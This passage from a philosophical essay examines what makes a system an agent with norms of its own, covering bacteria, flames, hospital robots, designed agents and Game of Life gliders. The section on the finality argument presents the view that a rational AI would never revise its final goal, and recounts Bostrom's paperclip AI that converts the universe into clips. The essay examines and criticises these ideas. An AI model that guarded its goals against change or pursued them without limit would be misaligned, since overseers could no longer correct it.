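   - 1.2. The processes outside *S* that can affect *S*, and that *S* affects, make up its environment *E*.
   - 1.3. *S* depends on certain conditions, which *S* itself specifies and which in turn depend on *E*.
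2. *S* modulates *C* adaptively.
   - 2.1. To modulate *C* is to alter the constraints that determine the coupling, in a way that depends on *S*.
   - 2.2. The modulation is adaptive if the change in *C* helps to maintain some of the processes that constitute *S*.

A bacterium's metabolism produces enzymes and a membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for the metabolism to work. If the membrane breaks, the contents disperse and the reactions stop (1.1). The bacterium takes up sugar from the surrounding water, which reduces the amount left (1.2). How much sugar it needs depends on its metabolism, while the amount available depends on the water (1.3). It swims by rotating long filaments called flagella, and changes course by changing how often they reverse direction (2.1). When this brings it to more sugar, the sugar feeds the reactions that power the flagella (2.2).

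Individuality comes from clause 1.1 and asymmetry from clause 2. Norms come from clauses 1.1 and 1.3 together, because changes inside or outside the bacterium can break up the network in specific ways. None of the clauses uses the words "agent", "action" or "goal", so the definition avoids the circularity that the paper identifies in other definitions. One flaw is that clause 1.2, read literally, leaves the Sun out of a plant's environment, because the plant has no effect on the Sun. The informal discussion is broader and includes whatever can affect the system or is necessary for its continued existence.

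Barandiaran and colleagues assess agency "for a particular coupling" rather than for the whole system, much as Sanchis asks whether an agent is autonomous with regard to a single attribute. The kitten may well be an agent when it crawls towards its mother, though it is not one when it is being warmed. Similarly, a person with a hand tremor is the agent of reaching for a glass with that hand, but not of the tremor.

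A more serious difficulty is that clause 2.2 seems to rule out failure by definition. If a change is adaptive only when it helps, then a bacterium that swims into poison isn't an agent for that coupling at all, rather than an agent that regulates it badly. Barandiaran and colleagues partly avoid this by describing an agent as something that modulates its coupling systematically and repeatedly. One can then ask whether swimming in this way generally maintains the bacterium, even if it doesn't in this case.

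Barandiaran has since given a fuller account of failure. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, insists that nothing has a function unless it could also malfunction, and works out the idea for a very simple imaginary cell. Three substances, A, B and C, produce one another from food F. The cycle also gives off waste W and membrane molecules M, which join up to enclose it:

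```
A      →  B + W
B      →  C + M
C + F  →  2A
```

One full turn of the cycle uses one F and turns one A into two. The parts depend on one another's speed. B has to produce M fast enough to replace decaying membrane molecules. The membrane has to let F in slowly enough that the cell does not burst, but fast enough that the cycle does not run down. Barandiaran says that the parts "dynamically presuppose" one another and the function of each part is to operate as the others presuppose.

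On this account, whether a process fails depends on its direction and speed. For every state in which the cell can exist, its other processes determine what has to change, and how quickly, to keep it away from its viability limit, beyond which it ceases to exist. Barandiaran calls these requirements the normative field. Suppose the cell loses ten membrane molecules a minute. If B yields only six a minute, it works in the right direction but too slowly, and is subfunctional. If an altered B yields a substance that makes holes in the membrane, it is malfunctional, and if it yields nothing, it is nonfunctional. The cell may survive for a while in any of these states, so it can fail by its own standard before it ceases to exist, even if no one notices.

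### Flames, storms and cells

Clause 1.1 also seems to fit a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporises wax, the burning vapour produces more heat, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Moreno and colleagues point out that a flame even recovers from a small puff of air, as its temperature rises again and the upward flow resumes. They argue that it is still not autonomous, because it only reacts to disturbances and cannot act selectively. They also discuss the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee's proposal that action requires a choice between alternatives, since otherwise each state just follows from the last by physical law.

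The word "choice" needs care, because a bacterium's states also follow from physical law. The difference between a bacterium and a flame must lie in the parts those laws act on. Cells contain what these writers call constraints. The standard example is an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction without being used up in it. The cell makes the enzyme with the help of other constraints, and many recent versions of the account require constraints to depend on and enable one another in this way. A cell can therefore regulate different processes separately, whereas a flame has hardly any separate parts to regulate.

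*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) draws the line in much the same place. A tornado maintains its own pattern and has large effects on its surroundings, but all the air in it contributes in the same way, and when the weather changes it can do nothing to survive. Barandiaran allows for intermediate cases, such as supercell thunderstorms, which have distinct parts and a history of their own. Deciding which side of the line a glider in the Game of Life falls on requires an exact analysis of the glider.

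### Why agents need not be alive

All the clear examples so far are living things, but the definition does not mention life or metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient but not necessary for agency. The processes in clause 1.1 may be chemical reactions, patterns of activity in a brain, loops of perception and movement, or social habits. Someone who plays the violin every day keeps up the skill, the ear and the inclination that lead her to play again the next day. If she stops, all of these fade, even though she stays healthy. So if something goes wrong in her playing, it can threaten the habit without threatening her life.

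Extending the account in this way creates a problem, because smoking is also a self-maintaining habit, and what maintains it harms the smoker's body. Barandiaran and colleagues allow several self-maintaining organisations to overlap in one body, but their definition doesn't determine which of the conflicting norms is the smoker's own. This may not be a fault, since they offer it as a definition of minimal agency, but anyone who applies it to people will need to add to it.

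Moreno and colleagues link autonomy more closely to life, and think that autonomy defines life. They write that if someone built a truly autonomous system, we might call it alive, and that this would matter more than its being artificial. The disagreement may be largely about the word "alive", since both sides accept that such a system could exist. Tomczyk also holds that an agent need not be alive, and gives the example of a person and a smartphone working so closely together that they form one cognitive system. But Tomczyk acknowledges that the person, not the phone, supplies the purpose, so the example shows at most that an agent can have lifeless parts. Tomczyk expects that a wholly artificial agent, if anyone ever creates one, will work just like a living organism without being biologically alive.

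An agent's norms also do not have to originate inside it. People learn social norms from others, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept these as a person's own norms once she has adopted them. She then acts according to the norm, succeeds or fails by it, and feels some effect of this, for example on her identity in the eyes of others. A new doctor may wash her hands only because the hospital requires it, but the norm has become her own if, years later, she would feel that she had failed as a doctor by forgetting, even if nobody had seen.

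The same test explains why they refuse to treat a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. The decisive problem is that success or failure has no effect on the processes that make up the system, not that somebody else supplied the function. A thermostat's switching, for example, does nothing to build or repair the thermostat. Its existence may still depend on its performance if a householder throws out thermostats that perform badly, but only because the householder connects the two. A householder who never looked at the thermostat would leave it on the wall whether or not it worked.

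### Norms from a history of selection

Evolution is another possible source of norms that needs no observer, and many philosophers of biology look to it instead of organisation. In Karen Neander's summary, which Barandiaran quotes, a part functions properly when it can do what selection favoured it for, and malfunctions when it cannot. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, not by thumping. A heart therefore malfunctions if it cannot pump, but not merely because it is silent. Dennett also looks to evolution when he suggests that natural selection does for people what the owner does for the vending machine.

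On this view, a heart that has never pumped properly can still count as failing, because it descends from hearts that did. The view also easily accounts for reproduction, since selection explains why salmon swim upriver, spawn and die even though this does nothing for their own survival. Organisational accounts need a more complicated explanation of reproduction. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, notes that defenders of these accounts also apply the idea of a self-maintaining organisation to relations between generations. That may be good biology, but it seems to move the norm from the individual fish to its lineage.

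The main complaint against the selection view is that history has no effect on what a system does now. Two cells could be identical molecule for molecule, even if one had ancestors going back billions of years and the other was assembled by chance a minute ago. Both would take in food in the same way, and die in the same way when it ran out. Yet on the selection view, only the cell with ancestors could malfunction. Barandiaran adds that a new trait may benefit the first organism that has it, but the selection view cannot count this benefit as the trait's function. The view may also be circular, because explaining why selection favoured a trait seems to presuppose that the trait already did something useful.

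The point about causes is correct, but it doesn't refute the selection view. Its defenders can say that history is meant to explain why there are hearts, not how they pump, and that this is often what people want to know when they ask what something is for. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that a system's present organisation can also explain why there are hearts. Pumping helps to keep the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart, so the heart's activity is part of the reason it is still there. This explains well why the heart lasts from one day to the next, but less obviously why embryos grow hearts in the first place.

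The two views may answer different questions. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* takes such a position, accepting selection histories as part of a pluralist account of function but calling for a more forward-looking approach to norms. The organisational view gives the better account of what counts as failure for an individual agent. Selection can favour behaviour that destroys the individual, as it does in salmon, so even a norm that selection sets independently of any observer can be a poor guide to how the individual is faring.

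### From a fact to a standard

The organisational view infers what a system ought to do from what it needs in order to exist, and Corti argues that this inference fails. Defenders of organisational accounts typically write that a system has to behave in a certain way because "otherwise the system would cease to exist". That is a causal claim, and similar claims are true of almost everything. A puddle will cease to exist if the sun shines on it for long enough, but nobody concludes that the sun ought not to shine on it.

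Corti does not think it helps to add that an organism provides its own conditions of existence, since this is a further fact about how the organism persists and does not entail that it should persist. Other critics have complained that organisational accounts find norms in too many systems. Corti traces this complaint to the same gap in the argument, which is plausible, since so many systems have conditions for persisting.

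Jonas answers by appealing to experience, arguing that we can recognise purposes in living things because we are alive ourselves. Di Paolo and Iizuka agree. They argue that our experiences of regularity in the physical world and of purposes in ourselves and others are both reliable and repeatable, and they see no good reason to call only the regularity real. Kant was more cautious. Moss (2024), in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, explains that Kant thought biologists cannot avoid judging organisms to be purposive, but that this judgement guides their research without explaining how purposes could arise in nature. Moss asks whether recent work on autonomy has got any further, and Jonas's answer does not show that it has. A person knows that hunger matters to her, but she knows this as a creature with feelings, so her experience is weak evidence that anything matters to a bacterium.

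A better reply is that a claim about a bacterium's norm is already a factual claim, of a special kind, so there is no need to derive a standard from the facts. A norm in this sense is a standard of success or failure. It imposes no moral demand and gives nobody else a reason to feed the bacterium. We then need to know which facts count as norms, and being a condition for the system's persistence is not enough. Barandiaran and colleagues also require the system to compensate for departures from the norm, and both the norm and the compensation to come from within the system.

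This requirement excludes the puddle, which does nothing to keep itself from drying up. It also excludes the thermostat, which compensates for departures from its target but does not need the target in order to exist. The bacterium meets the requirement. It changes its exchange with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain it (adaptive regulation), and the processes it maintains are the ones that do the regulating. The philosopher Denis Walsh, whom Barandiaran quotes, observes that when a goal-directed system keeps the same goal as its circumstances vary, its means vary systematically with them. This gives a rough test for compensation that anyone can carry out on a bacterium, and the result does not depend on what the experimenter wants.

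The reply resembles Corti's suggestion to stipulate the connection between organisation and norms instead of claiming to deduce it. Defenders can then no longer say that they have discovered an "ought" inside the cell, and a critic may prefer to use the word "norm" differently. But defenders can still say that their usage marks a real difference between bacteria and thermostats, and that it allows for failures no observer has noticed. That seems to be enough to answer Dennett, who doubted that anything has norms of its own.

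Staying alive need not be an agent's highest standard. A hunger striker acts against the needs of her metabolism, but the standard she acts by is still her own. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they do not tie all norms to metabolism. But they would have to find some other self-maintaining organisation that her refusal to eat helps to sustain, perhaps a way of life or a political identity, and it is not obvious that there always is one.

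A system can also have a norm without being able to tell how well it is meeting it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from the dependencies among all its processes. They describe the gut bacterium *E. coli* as registering only how the concentration of an attractive chemical rises and falls as its flagella turn, with no access to its own movement through space. A rising concentration usually means more food, but the bacterium swims just as readily towards some chemicals that don't feed it.

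## What it would take for an agent to evaluate itself and revise its standards

To govern itself, an agent would need to have a standard of its own, detect when it deviates from that standard, be affected by failing to meet it, and be able to revise it. A bacterium has a standard of its own but registers little about how well it is meeting it. Many machines measure exactly how far they are from a target, but nothing in their own organisation depends on that target.

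### Four capacities and one battery

A robot that carries medicines around a hospital might have a minimum battery charge of 20 per cent, set by its maker, and a light that comes on whenever the charge is lower. The robot can therefore detect when it misses a standard. But it drives just as well at 19 per cent as at 21, so missing the standard has no effect on it apart from turning on the light.

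If nobody plugs the robot in, its motors weaken and it eventually stops in a corridor. Failure now affects the robot, because it can no longer do what it did before. But the standard is still not its own, because it does nothing to keep itself charged and its parts last as well on a shelf as in use. If someone plugs it in next month, it will work as before, and only the hospital will have been worse off in the meantime.

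Suppose a robot uses its charge to keep rebuilding its worn parts, including the motors that take it to the charger, and that without charge these parts decay until nobody can restart it. On the organisational view, staying charged is then the robot's own norm, even though its maker chose the figure of 20 per cent. A robot that drove itself to the charger but repaired nothing would be a harder case, because its hardware would last even without the activity that keeps it running. If the self-repairing robot registers a low charge and heads for the charger, it is also capable of normative self-evaluation, which means registering success or failure by a norm of its own and adjusting its behaviour accordingly.

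A hospital robot that judges its actions by whether they keep it charged may still be unable to revise that norm. If it learns that 15 per cent charge is always enough to reach the charger and lowers its threshold for returning, it has changed how it stays charged but not its aim of staying charged. It would have revised its standard if, in a fire, it used its last charge to lead patients out because it had come to value their safety above its own survival. Following an exception for fires that its maker had programmed would not count as revising the standard.

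Having a more advanced capacity does not imply having the simpler ones, either. A program can alter the standard it works to by overwriting its target with a random number, without having any standard of its own.

### Whether a rational agent could change its final goal

Full autonomy in Totschnig's sense requires revision, because the agent must decide its own goal. According to a common argument, however, no rational agent would ever revise its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. A rational agent, on this view, has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. The agent compares its options by the scores it expects, and changing the utility function is just one more option. Let *U* be the current function and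 *V* a possible replacement:

```
keep U:    the U-score to expect if the agent goes on pursuing U
adopt V:   the U-score to expect if the agent pursues V from now on
```

The agent uses *U* on both lines because *U* is the only function it has when it decides. Suppose a factory controller scores outcomes by the number of paper clips. It expects to make 1,000 clips if it keeps this goal, and 10 clips and 5,000 staples if it changes its goal to making staples. Staples would count towards its score only after the change, so it compares 1,000 clips with 10 and keeps its goal.

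Bostrom illustrates how dangerous an AI could be if it kept its original goal while becoming far more intelligent than any person. He imagines one whose goal is to make paper clips, and which ends by turning the whole universe into them. The same reasoning is also grounds for hope, since an AI whose final goal was to serve humanity would never give up that goal.

One objection to the finality argument is that people sometimes abandon the cause to which they have devoted their lives. Defenders reply that human minds are the messy result of evolution and never had a truly final goal. Another objection is that pursuing a goal such as making paper clips without limit seems unintelligent. Defenders reply that an artificial mind need not share our sense of the absurd, and might value what we call obstinacy as consistency. Totschnig thinks both replies have some force, and so looks for the argument's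 mistake in its assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

Totschnig argues that what a goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. An AI told to make as many paper clips as possible must decide what counts as a paper clip, and whether a bent wire still counts when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Specifying the exact alloy and shape would not remove the problem, because technical terms also rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, someone given an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide whether to give up or work out what the instruction's author would have wanted. As an AI learns, its goal may therefore come to require something quite different, even if the name stays the same. Totschnig regards this as full autonomy for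 all practical purposes.

That conclusion seems too strong. If a manager asks for something impossible and an employee works out what the manager must have meant, the employee uses a good deal of judgement but is still following instructions. The reinterpretation may make the agent unpredictable, as Totschnig says, without making the standard the agent's own.

Totschnig's other argument is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is binding only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Totschnig considers four accounts of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. On each account, Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

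This argument does concern an agent's own standards, but it moves too quickly from understanding to motivation. Someone can fully understand why chess players care about winning without caring about it themselves. Likewise, an AI might know that its goal lacks a justification and keep pursuing it. Dung similarly argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a highly intelligent system may know which final goal is morally adequate and be able to reconsider its own. But if its only final goal is *G*, and *G* does not include being moral, then in most situations it has no instrumental reason to change. Totschnig would presumably reply that *G* cannot give the system reasons unless some value supports *G*. The disagreement is therefore about what reasons are, and imagining a more intelligent agent does not resolve it.

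### How programs represent goals

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig from a computer science perspective and rejects the finality argument on more practical grounds. The argument works only for an agent that predicts the results of its actions perfectly. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so every agent's model is imperfect. Even an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score may therefore change its utility function by mistake. For example, the hospital robot might install a software update to save power without predicting that the update would also alter its goals.

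A change like this shows that a final goal need not be permanent, but it's hardly an exercise of autonomy. A person whose character changes after a blow to the head has not given herself a new law. Dennis also argues that an agent might change its utility function deliberately, because real programs often do something other than maximise expected utility. A program short of time or memory may choose an action that is good enough. It may choose a safe option over a risky one with a higher expected score, or put any action that satisfies some logical condition ahead of any that does not, whatever the rewards. Dennis accepts that one could describe all these methods as approximations to a more complicated utility function. But programs use them because that function is so hard to calculate, and nothing guarantees that a program using them won't choose a new goal.

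In AI planning, a goal is usually a state of the world that the program either reaches or does not, such as having enough paper clips, rather than a quantity to maximise. The program can then take up another goal, but Dennis knows of no widely accepted method by which it could add new goals to its list. These systems therefore do not have full autonomy in Totschnig's sense either.

Totschnig thinks that an agent would use its values to choose its goals, and Dennis considers how a programmer might represent those values. They could be a hierarchy of utility functions, with serving humanity at the top and making paper clips lower down. When the world has enough paper clips, the agent would use the higher function to select something else to make. Values could also be explicit rules. Ronald Arkin and colleagues have designed an "ethical governor" that follows a symbolic version of the laws of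 war and can veto the targets an autonomous weapon selects. The governor only restricts the pursuit of existing goals, but Dennis sees no reason in principle why similar rules could not lead a program to adopt new goals.

Dennis expects Totschnig to object that a hierarchy still has a fixed function at the top, but doubts that this matters. A system that adopted and dropped many goals for the good of humanity would look fully autonomous to most people, and Dennis thinks it may be fully autonomous even if its utility function never changes. Most people's impressions are weak evidence, for the same reason that surprise was. But Dennis is right that it would be unreasonable to require an agent to have nothing fixed. To revise a standard for a reason, an agent needs another standard to judge it by. If the agent also had to have chosen that other standard for a reason, and so on without end, nobody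 could be autonomous.

A more reasonable requirement is that every standard be open to revision at some point, even though the agent must rely on some standards while it examines others. A person may question her ambition because it has damaged her friendships, and years later question one of those friendships because of what she has learned about honesty. An agent whose highest goals are fixed does not meet this requirement, however often it changes its lower ones, but an agent that can revise each of its values in light of the others might.

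### A plan of one's own

Boden's reflective modification, in which an agent examines and changes its own mechanisms, comes close to what Wheeler wants. But Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at its own life plan and adapt it in light of experience and evidence. Many philosophers suppose that such an agent has "pro-attitudes", roughly its higher-order desires, values and beliefs about what is worth approving or preferring. These partly define the self, and the agent plans its life by them. Wheeler describes an agent with values like these.

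Wheeler therefore asks whether an AI system could add new pro-attitudes on the basis of evidence. This seems a less daunting question than whether it could have a life plan. Wheeler cites Niker and colleagues, who argue that the brain adds pro-attitudes in this way by Bayesian inference, a rule for changing the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. AI researchers have used Bayesian methods for decades.

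Bayesian inference is easy to apply to a factual belief. Suppose the hospital robot gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that a certain charger is usually free. It then finds the charger in use, which would happen one time in ten if the hypothesis were true and six times in ten if it were false. The new probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 per cent. It is less clear what would count as evidence that patients' safety matters more than the robot's survival. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot would need to know how likely a given event would be if this were true and if it were false, and choosing those numbers already seems to require a view about values. An agent can use Bayesian inference to find out that its plan is failing, but it needs some further standard to judge that the plan was not worth pursuing.

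Wheeler also asks what makes a life plan the agent's own, and thinks the answer requires an account of the self and perhaps of consciousness. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer based on people's attitudes to their own desires. Someone may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The latter is a second-order desire, a desire about a desire, and on Frankfurt's account autonomy requires the capacity to form such desires and act on them. This helps with the smoker whose habit conflicts with her body's needs, a case the organisational view alone could not settle. If she wants to be rid of the craving, it is less her own than her wish to stop.

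An agent can have second-order desires and still be under its designer's influence. A programmer could give the hospital robot a second routine that rates its targets and approves the one for battery charge. The robot would then have something like a desire about its own desires, but the programmer would have supplied both. Similarly, someone who grows up being told that her opinions are worthless may sincerely approve of her own deference.

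For this reason, many philosophers add conditions about how a person came by her values and what she can do with them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, sort these into two kinds. Authenticity conditions require that the values and desires an agent acts on are its own and do not result from manipulation, oppression or other undue influence. Competency conditions require skills, such as reflecting critically on one's values and adopting aims after doing so, and attitudes, such as self-respect, self-trust and a sense of being entitled to set one's own aims.

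Formosa and colleagues argue that this would require an AI system to generate, modify and rank its own goals. It would also need a real choice among worthwhile options, unlike the man in the philosopher Joseph Raz's example, who is stuck in a pit and can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. Finally, it would need to be aware of itself as a distinct agent, so that it could examine and revise the values behind its choices. They conclude that current systems do not meet these conditions. They compare these systems to people who have grown up under severe oppression, because training, data and feedback impose values that the systems cannot critically revise.

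The comparison is apt where a system has no way to question what training has put into it. But not all training is oppressive. Parents and teachers also shape a child's values before she can assess them, so if this alone ruled out personal autonomy, no one would be autonomous. The deferential person's upbringing was oppressive partly because it damaged her ability to question it later. That is a failure of competency as much as of authenticity, and it leaves open whether being designed is a further obstacle to autonomy.

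### Acting for coherent reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, look for a standard that would not depend on a designer's preferences. They object to definitions that equate autonomy with independence, including Franklin and Graesser's, and follow Kant in tying it to reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
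2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

Everything an agent does has a causal explanation, whether in nerves or in circuits, but an action can also be explained by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only causes, but someone who holds her breath to stop hiccups does so because she has heard that it works and thinks it worth a try. Hooker and Kim think it unreasonable to credit a mosquito with such deliberation, so its bite is not an action. A machine could act in this sense even though an algorithm determines everything it does.

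The ethics comes from the idea that a good reason is good for anyone in the same position. An agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Hooker and Kim apply this test to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time when its patients are not in danger. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would ignore sirens, and using them would no longer save time. A programmer might try to evade the test by writing a separate instruction for each route and hour, so that each applied too rarely to affect other drivers. Hooker and Kim reply that the test applies to the real reason for using the siren, which is the same on every route.

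The test does not forbid all lies. When the Nazi police came looking for Anne Frank's family, people in the building where the family was hiding said they did not know where to find them. They wanted to avoid giving the family away, and they could still have achieved that if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had believed nobody.

This proposal is an attractive answer to the question of where an agent's standard comes from. If a rule follows from having reasons at all, it binds a machine regardless of what the designer wanted, much as arithmetic does. But the rule only tests plans, so the ambulance would still need to get the aim of transporting patients from somewhere else, and an imposed aim can pass the test as easily as one of its own.

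The conclusion that autonomous actions cannot be unethical is also hard to accept. A swindler who lies whenever it benefits her fails the test, so on this account her lying is mere behaviour, like a reflex. Yet her reasons explain her lies well enough for a court to convict her. It seems better to say that she acted autonomously but unethically, and that the test describes what consistent reasoning requires.

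### When someone designed the agent

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots could have every capacity that moral agents need and still not be autonomous, because other agents gave them those capacities. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) examines this claim through imaginary cases in which someone tampers with a person.

In a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a university dean wants Beth, a philosopher with a full life outside work, to be more like her industrious colleague Ann. Scientists secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so, but many people feel that only Ann is autonomous. If they are right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history, because the two women now have the same psychology. In another of Mele's cases, the interference happens at conception. Diana, a being who can predict everything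 that will follow, assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom so that the resulting man, Ernie, will do what she wants thirty years later. Gudmunsen uses a version, also suggested by Mele, in which Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do. Ernie grows up to deliberate rationally like anyone else, although Diana has in effect designed him.

Frankfurt accepts that people like Beth and Ernie can be responsible for what they do, because he thinks responsibility depends on what people are like, not on how they became that way. The philosopher John Martin Fischer treats the two cases differently because the scientists override values that Beth already had. Ernie has no earlier values to override, so Fischer considers the mechanisms behind his decisions to be his own. Gudmunsen disagrees with both and thinks neither Beth nor Ernie is autonomous. The difficulty for this position is explaining how Ernie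 differs from other people, whose genes and upbringing also shaped them before they could object.

Gudmunsen's explanation is that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. The causal source, an idea Gudmunsen takes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is the earlier cause on which the action depends most reliably across different circumstances. If I go home after work, the source is normally my decision, because I would have stayed out if I had decided to, and in many other circumstances I would still have gone home if I had decided to. In Ernie's case the source is Diana's decision, because he would have acted differently if she had wanted something else.

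Parents do not have this kind of control. They choose to have a child, but chance and biology determine her genes, and her actions do not follow reliably from what her parents intended. Her upbringing may produce particular habits and tastes, but not enough of what she does to undermine her autonomy in general. Evolution strongly influences her desires, for instance by giving her a taste for sugar and salt, but it is not an agent and so does not take her autonomy away.

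Gudmunsen concludes that a designed agent can be autonomous, but only if its designer is not the source of most of what it does. The hospital robot does not qualify, because if its maker had preferred a minimum charge of 30 per cent, the light would have come on at 30. Gudmunsen thinks the same is true of every artificial system that existed in 2023. This probably includes systems produced by nominally evolutionary methods, because their behaviour still depends more on the designers than on the evolutionary process. Choosing an agent's desires at random from a list would not help much, since someone has to write the list. Gudmunsen has more hope for artificial organisms that really evolve.

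If this is right, the origin of an agent's behaviour matters, and evolved programs have an advantage over hand-written ones. But the historical condition for autonomy gives a strange result when nobody is responsible for the interference. Suppose Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field. Gudmunsen accepts that she then meets the condition, although she would not if someone had arranged the field. Her values, her reasoning and the suddenness of the change are the same in both cases. Whether someone arranged the field may well matter when we ask whom to blame for what she does next, which is Gudmunsen's main concern, but it is harder to see how it could affect whether she now governs herself.

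It therefore helps to distinguish the origin of a norm from its ownership. An autonomous agent can pursue a goal that someone else supplied, as Ferreira recognises. But a goal does not become the agent's own just because no one has authority over the agent.

Whether a norm is an agent's own depends on how the norm relates to the agent now. A bacterium's norms are its own because it keeps rebuilding the organisation it inherited. A child learns honesty from her parents, and it becomes her own standard when she judges herself by it without them and could give it up if she found good reason to. The bacterium and the child did not choose their first norms, so not having chosen its own cannot by itself disqualify a designed machine. However, a designer can fix a norm so firmly that no experience or argument could change it, which parents usually cannot do. Such an agent could not revise that standard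 because of how it works now, and an agent whose norm became equally fixed by accident would have the same limitation.

Even if an agent's norms are its own, its designer may have done wrong by creating it. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Even if so, a willing servant might come to make the standards it started with its own, or reject them, as people sometimes do with the values they were taught in an upbringing that wronged them.

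### Autonomy without consciousness

An agent can be affected by failure without feeling anything. An empty battery stops the hospital robot without causing it distress, and even a machine that could revise its standards might have no experiences. Formosa and colleagues think that such a machine could perhaps be a moral agent in a limited sense, if it could weigh ethical principles against one another in a wide range of new situations. They argue that people would still owe it no moral concern for its own sake, because an agent is owed such concern only if it is conscious of its interests being promoted or frustrated. An agent could meet this condition without feeling pleasure or pain, like their imagined "Vulcan", who is still consciously aware when something has frustrated its interests. People might have practical reasons to treat a machine without consciousness well. Formosa and colleagues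 admit that their claim that moral concern requires consciousness needs more defence than they give it, and that it may conflict with the view that we have duties to ecosystems.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take the opposite view. They start from John Rawls's definition of a person in the political sense as anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, a view of what is worth pursuing. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with valid claims on others. They do not think any current system has both capacities, and they expect that one would most likely acquire them only through deliberate choices by its developers. On Gudmunsen's account, those choices could prevent the system from being autonomous.

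## The glider in the Game of Life, analysed exactly

According to the organisational view, an agent's norms come from a network of processes that keep one another going. For a glider in the Game of Life, it is possible to list all these processes and every situation that would destroy it, which nobody can do for a bacterium. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has studied gliders since 2004 as models of a minimal self-maintaining individual. With his results, we can check, cell by cell, whether a pattern that nobody wrote into the rule can have a norm of its own.

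### Five living cells and seventeen dead ones

Beer defines a glider as its five living cells plus the seventeen dead cells that touch them. The dead cells separate the living ones from the rest of the grid, so Beer treats them as a boundary, rather like a cell membrane. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis that extends Beer's work, explains that the boundary is needed because without it one could find a glider at every point of the grid at once. On a grid where every cell is alive, for example, any five cells in the right arrangement would count as a glider.

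Beer also reads the rule as a simple chemistry. Living and dead cells are two kinds of component, and a process takes the nine cells of a three-by-three block and yields the next state of the middle one. The first tick of the glider drawn earlier includes all four kinds of process: (2,1) comes alive, (1,2) dies, (2,3) stays alive and (2,2) stays dead. One process depends on another if it uses the other's product. For example, the newly living (2,1) is one of the three living neighbours that bring (3,1) to life a tick later. After four ticks these processes have rebuilt the whole pattern in a new place, so a glider, like an organism, keeps its form while replacing its matter.

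A glider can also be destroyed. If someone removes its top living cell, (1,2), at tick 0 and lets the rule run on an otherwise empty grid, the other four cells turn into a closed ring of six living cells within three ticks. The ring never moves or changes, so it is not a glider, even though every cell has followed the same rule as before.

### Trying every neighbourhood

The glider's twenty-two cells have twenty-four neighbours, each alive or dead, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible immediate surroundings. In 2014 Beer tested them all, with the rest of the grid empty, to see which left a glider after one tick. A glider has sixteen configurations, because each of its two shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket, has four orientations and two mirror images. The rule works the same way when the whole grid is rotated or reflected, so Beer needed to test only one wedge and one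 rocket. A glider remained in 72,440 of the wedge's possible surroundings (0.43 per cent) and 22,496 of the rocket's (0.13 per cent).

The surroundings that a glider survives fall into six classes, according to the configuration they leave it in. Two of the classes have the same effect as an empty grid. The others change the glider's shape or orientation, and some reverse its direction of travel. The effect depends on the glider as well as on its surroundings, since some surroundings that only turn a wedge would destroy a rocket.

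A glider that survives one tick may not survive the next, because the living cells around it also change under the rule. Of the 72,440 surroundings in which the wedge survives the first tick, only 4,458 still leave a glider after two ticks, and 2,241 after more than ten. In *Bittorio revisited* (2019), Beer followed the glider and its surroundings together on very small grids, where it was possible to work out every life a glider could have, given how it and its surroundings constrain each other.

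### Deriving the limit

Trying every case shows which surroundings destroy a glider, but not how this follows from its organisation. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul instead worked out the glider's viability limit from the processes.

Most models have an extrinsic limit, one that the modeller stipulates. A programmer might declare a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen concentration, even though the equations would run on below that level. An intrinsic limit follows from the system's own organisation. As far as Beer and colleagues know, nobody had derived one before for any individual that emerges from simpler parts. They did it in four steps:

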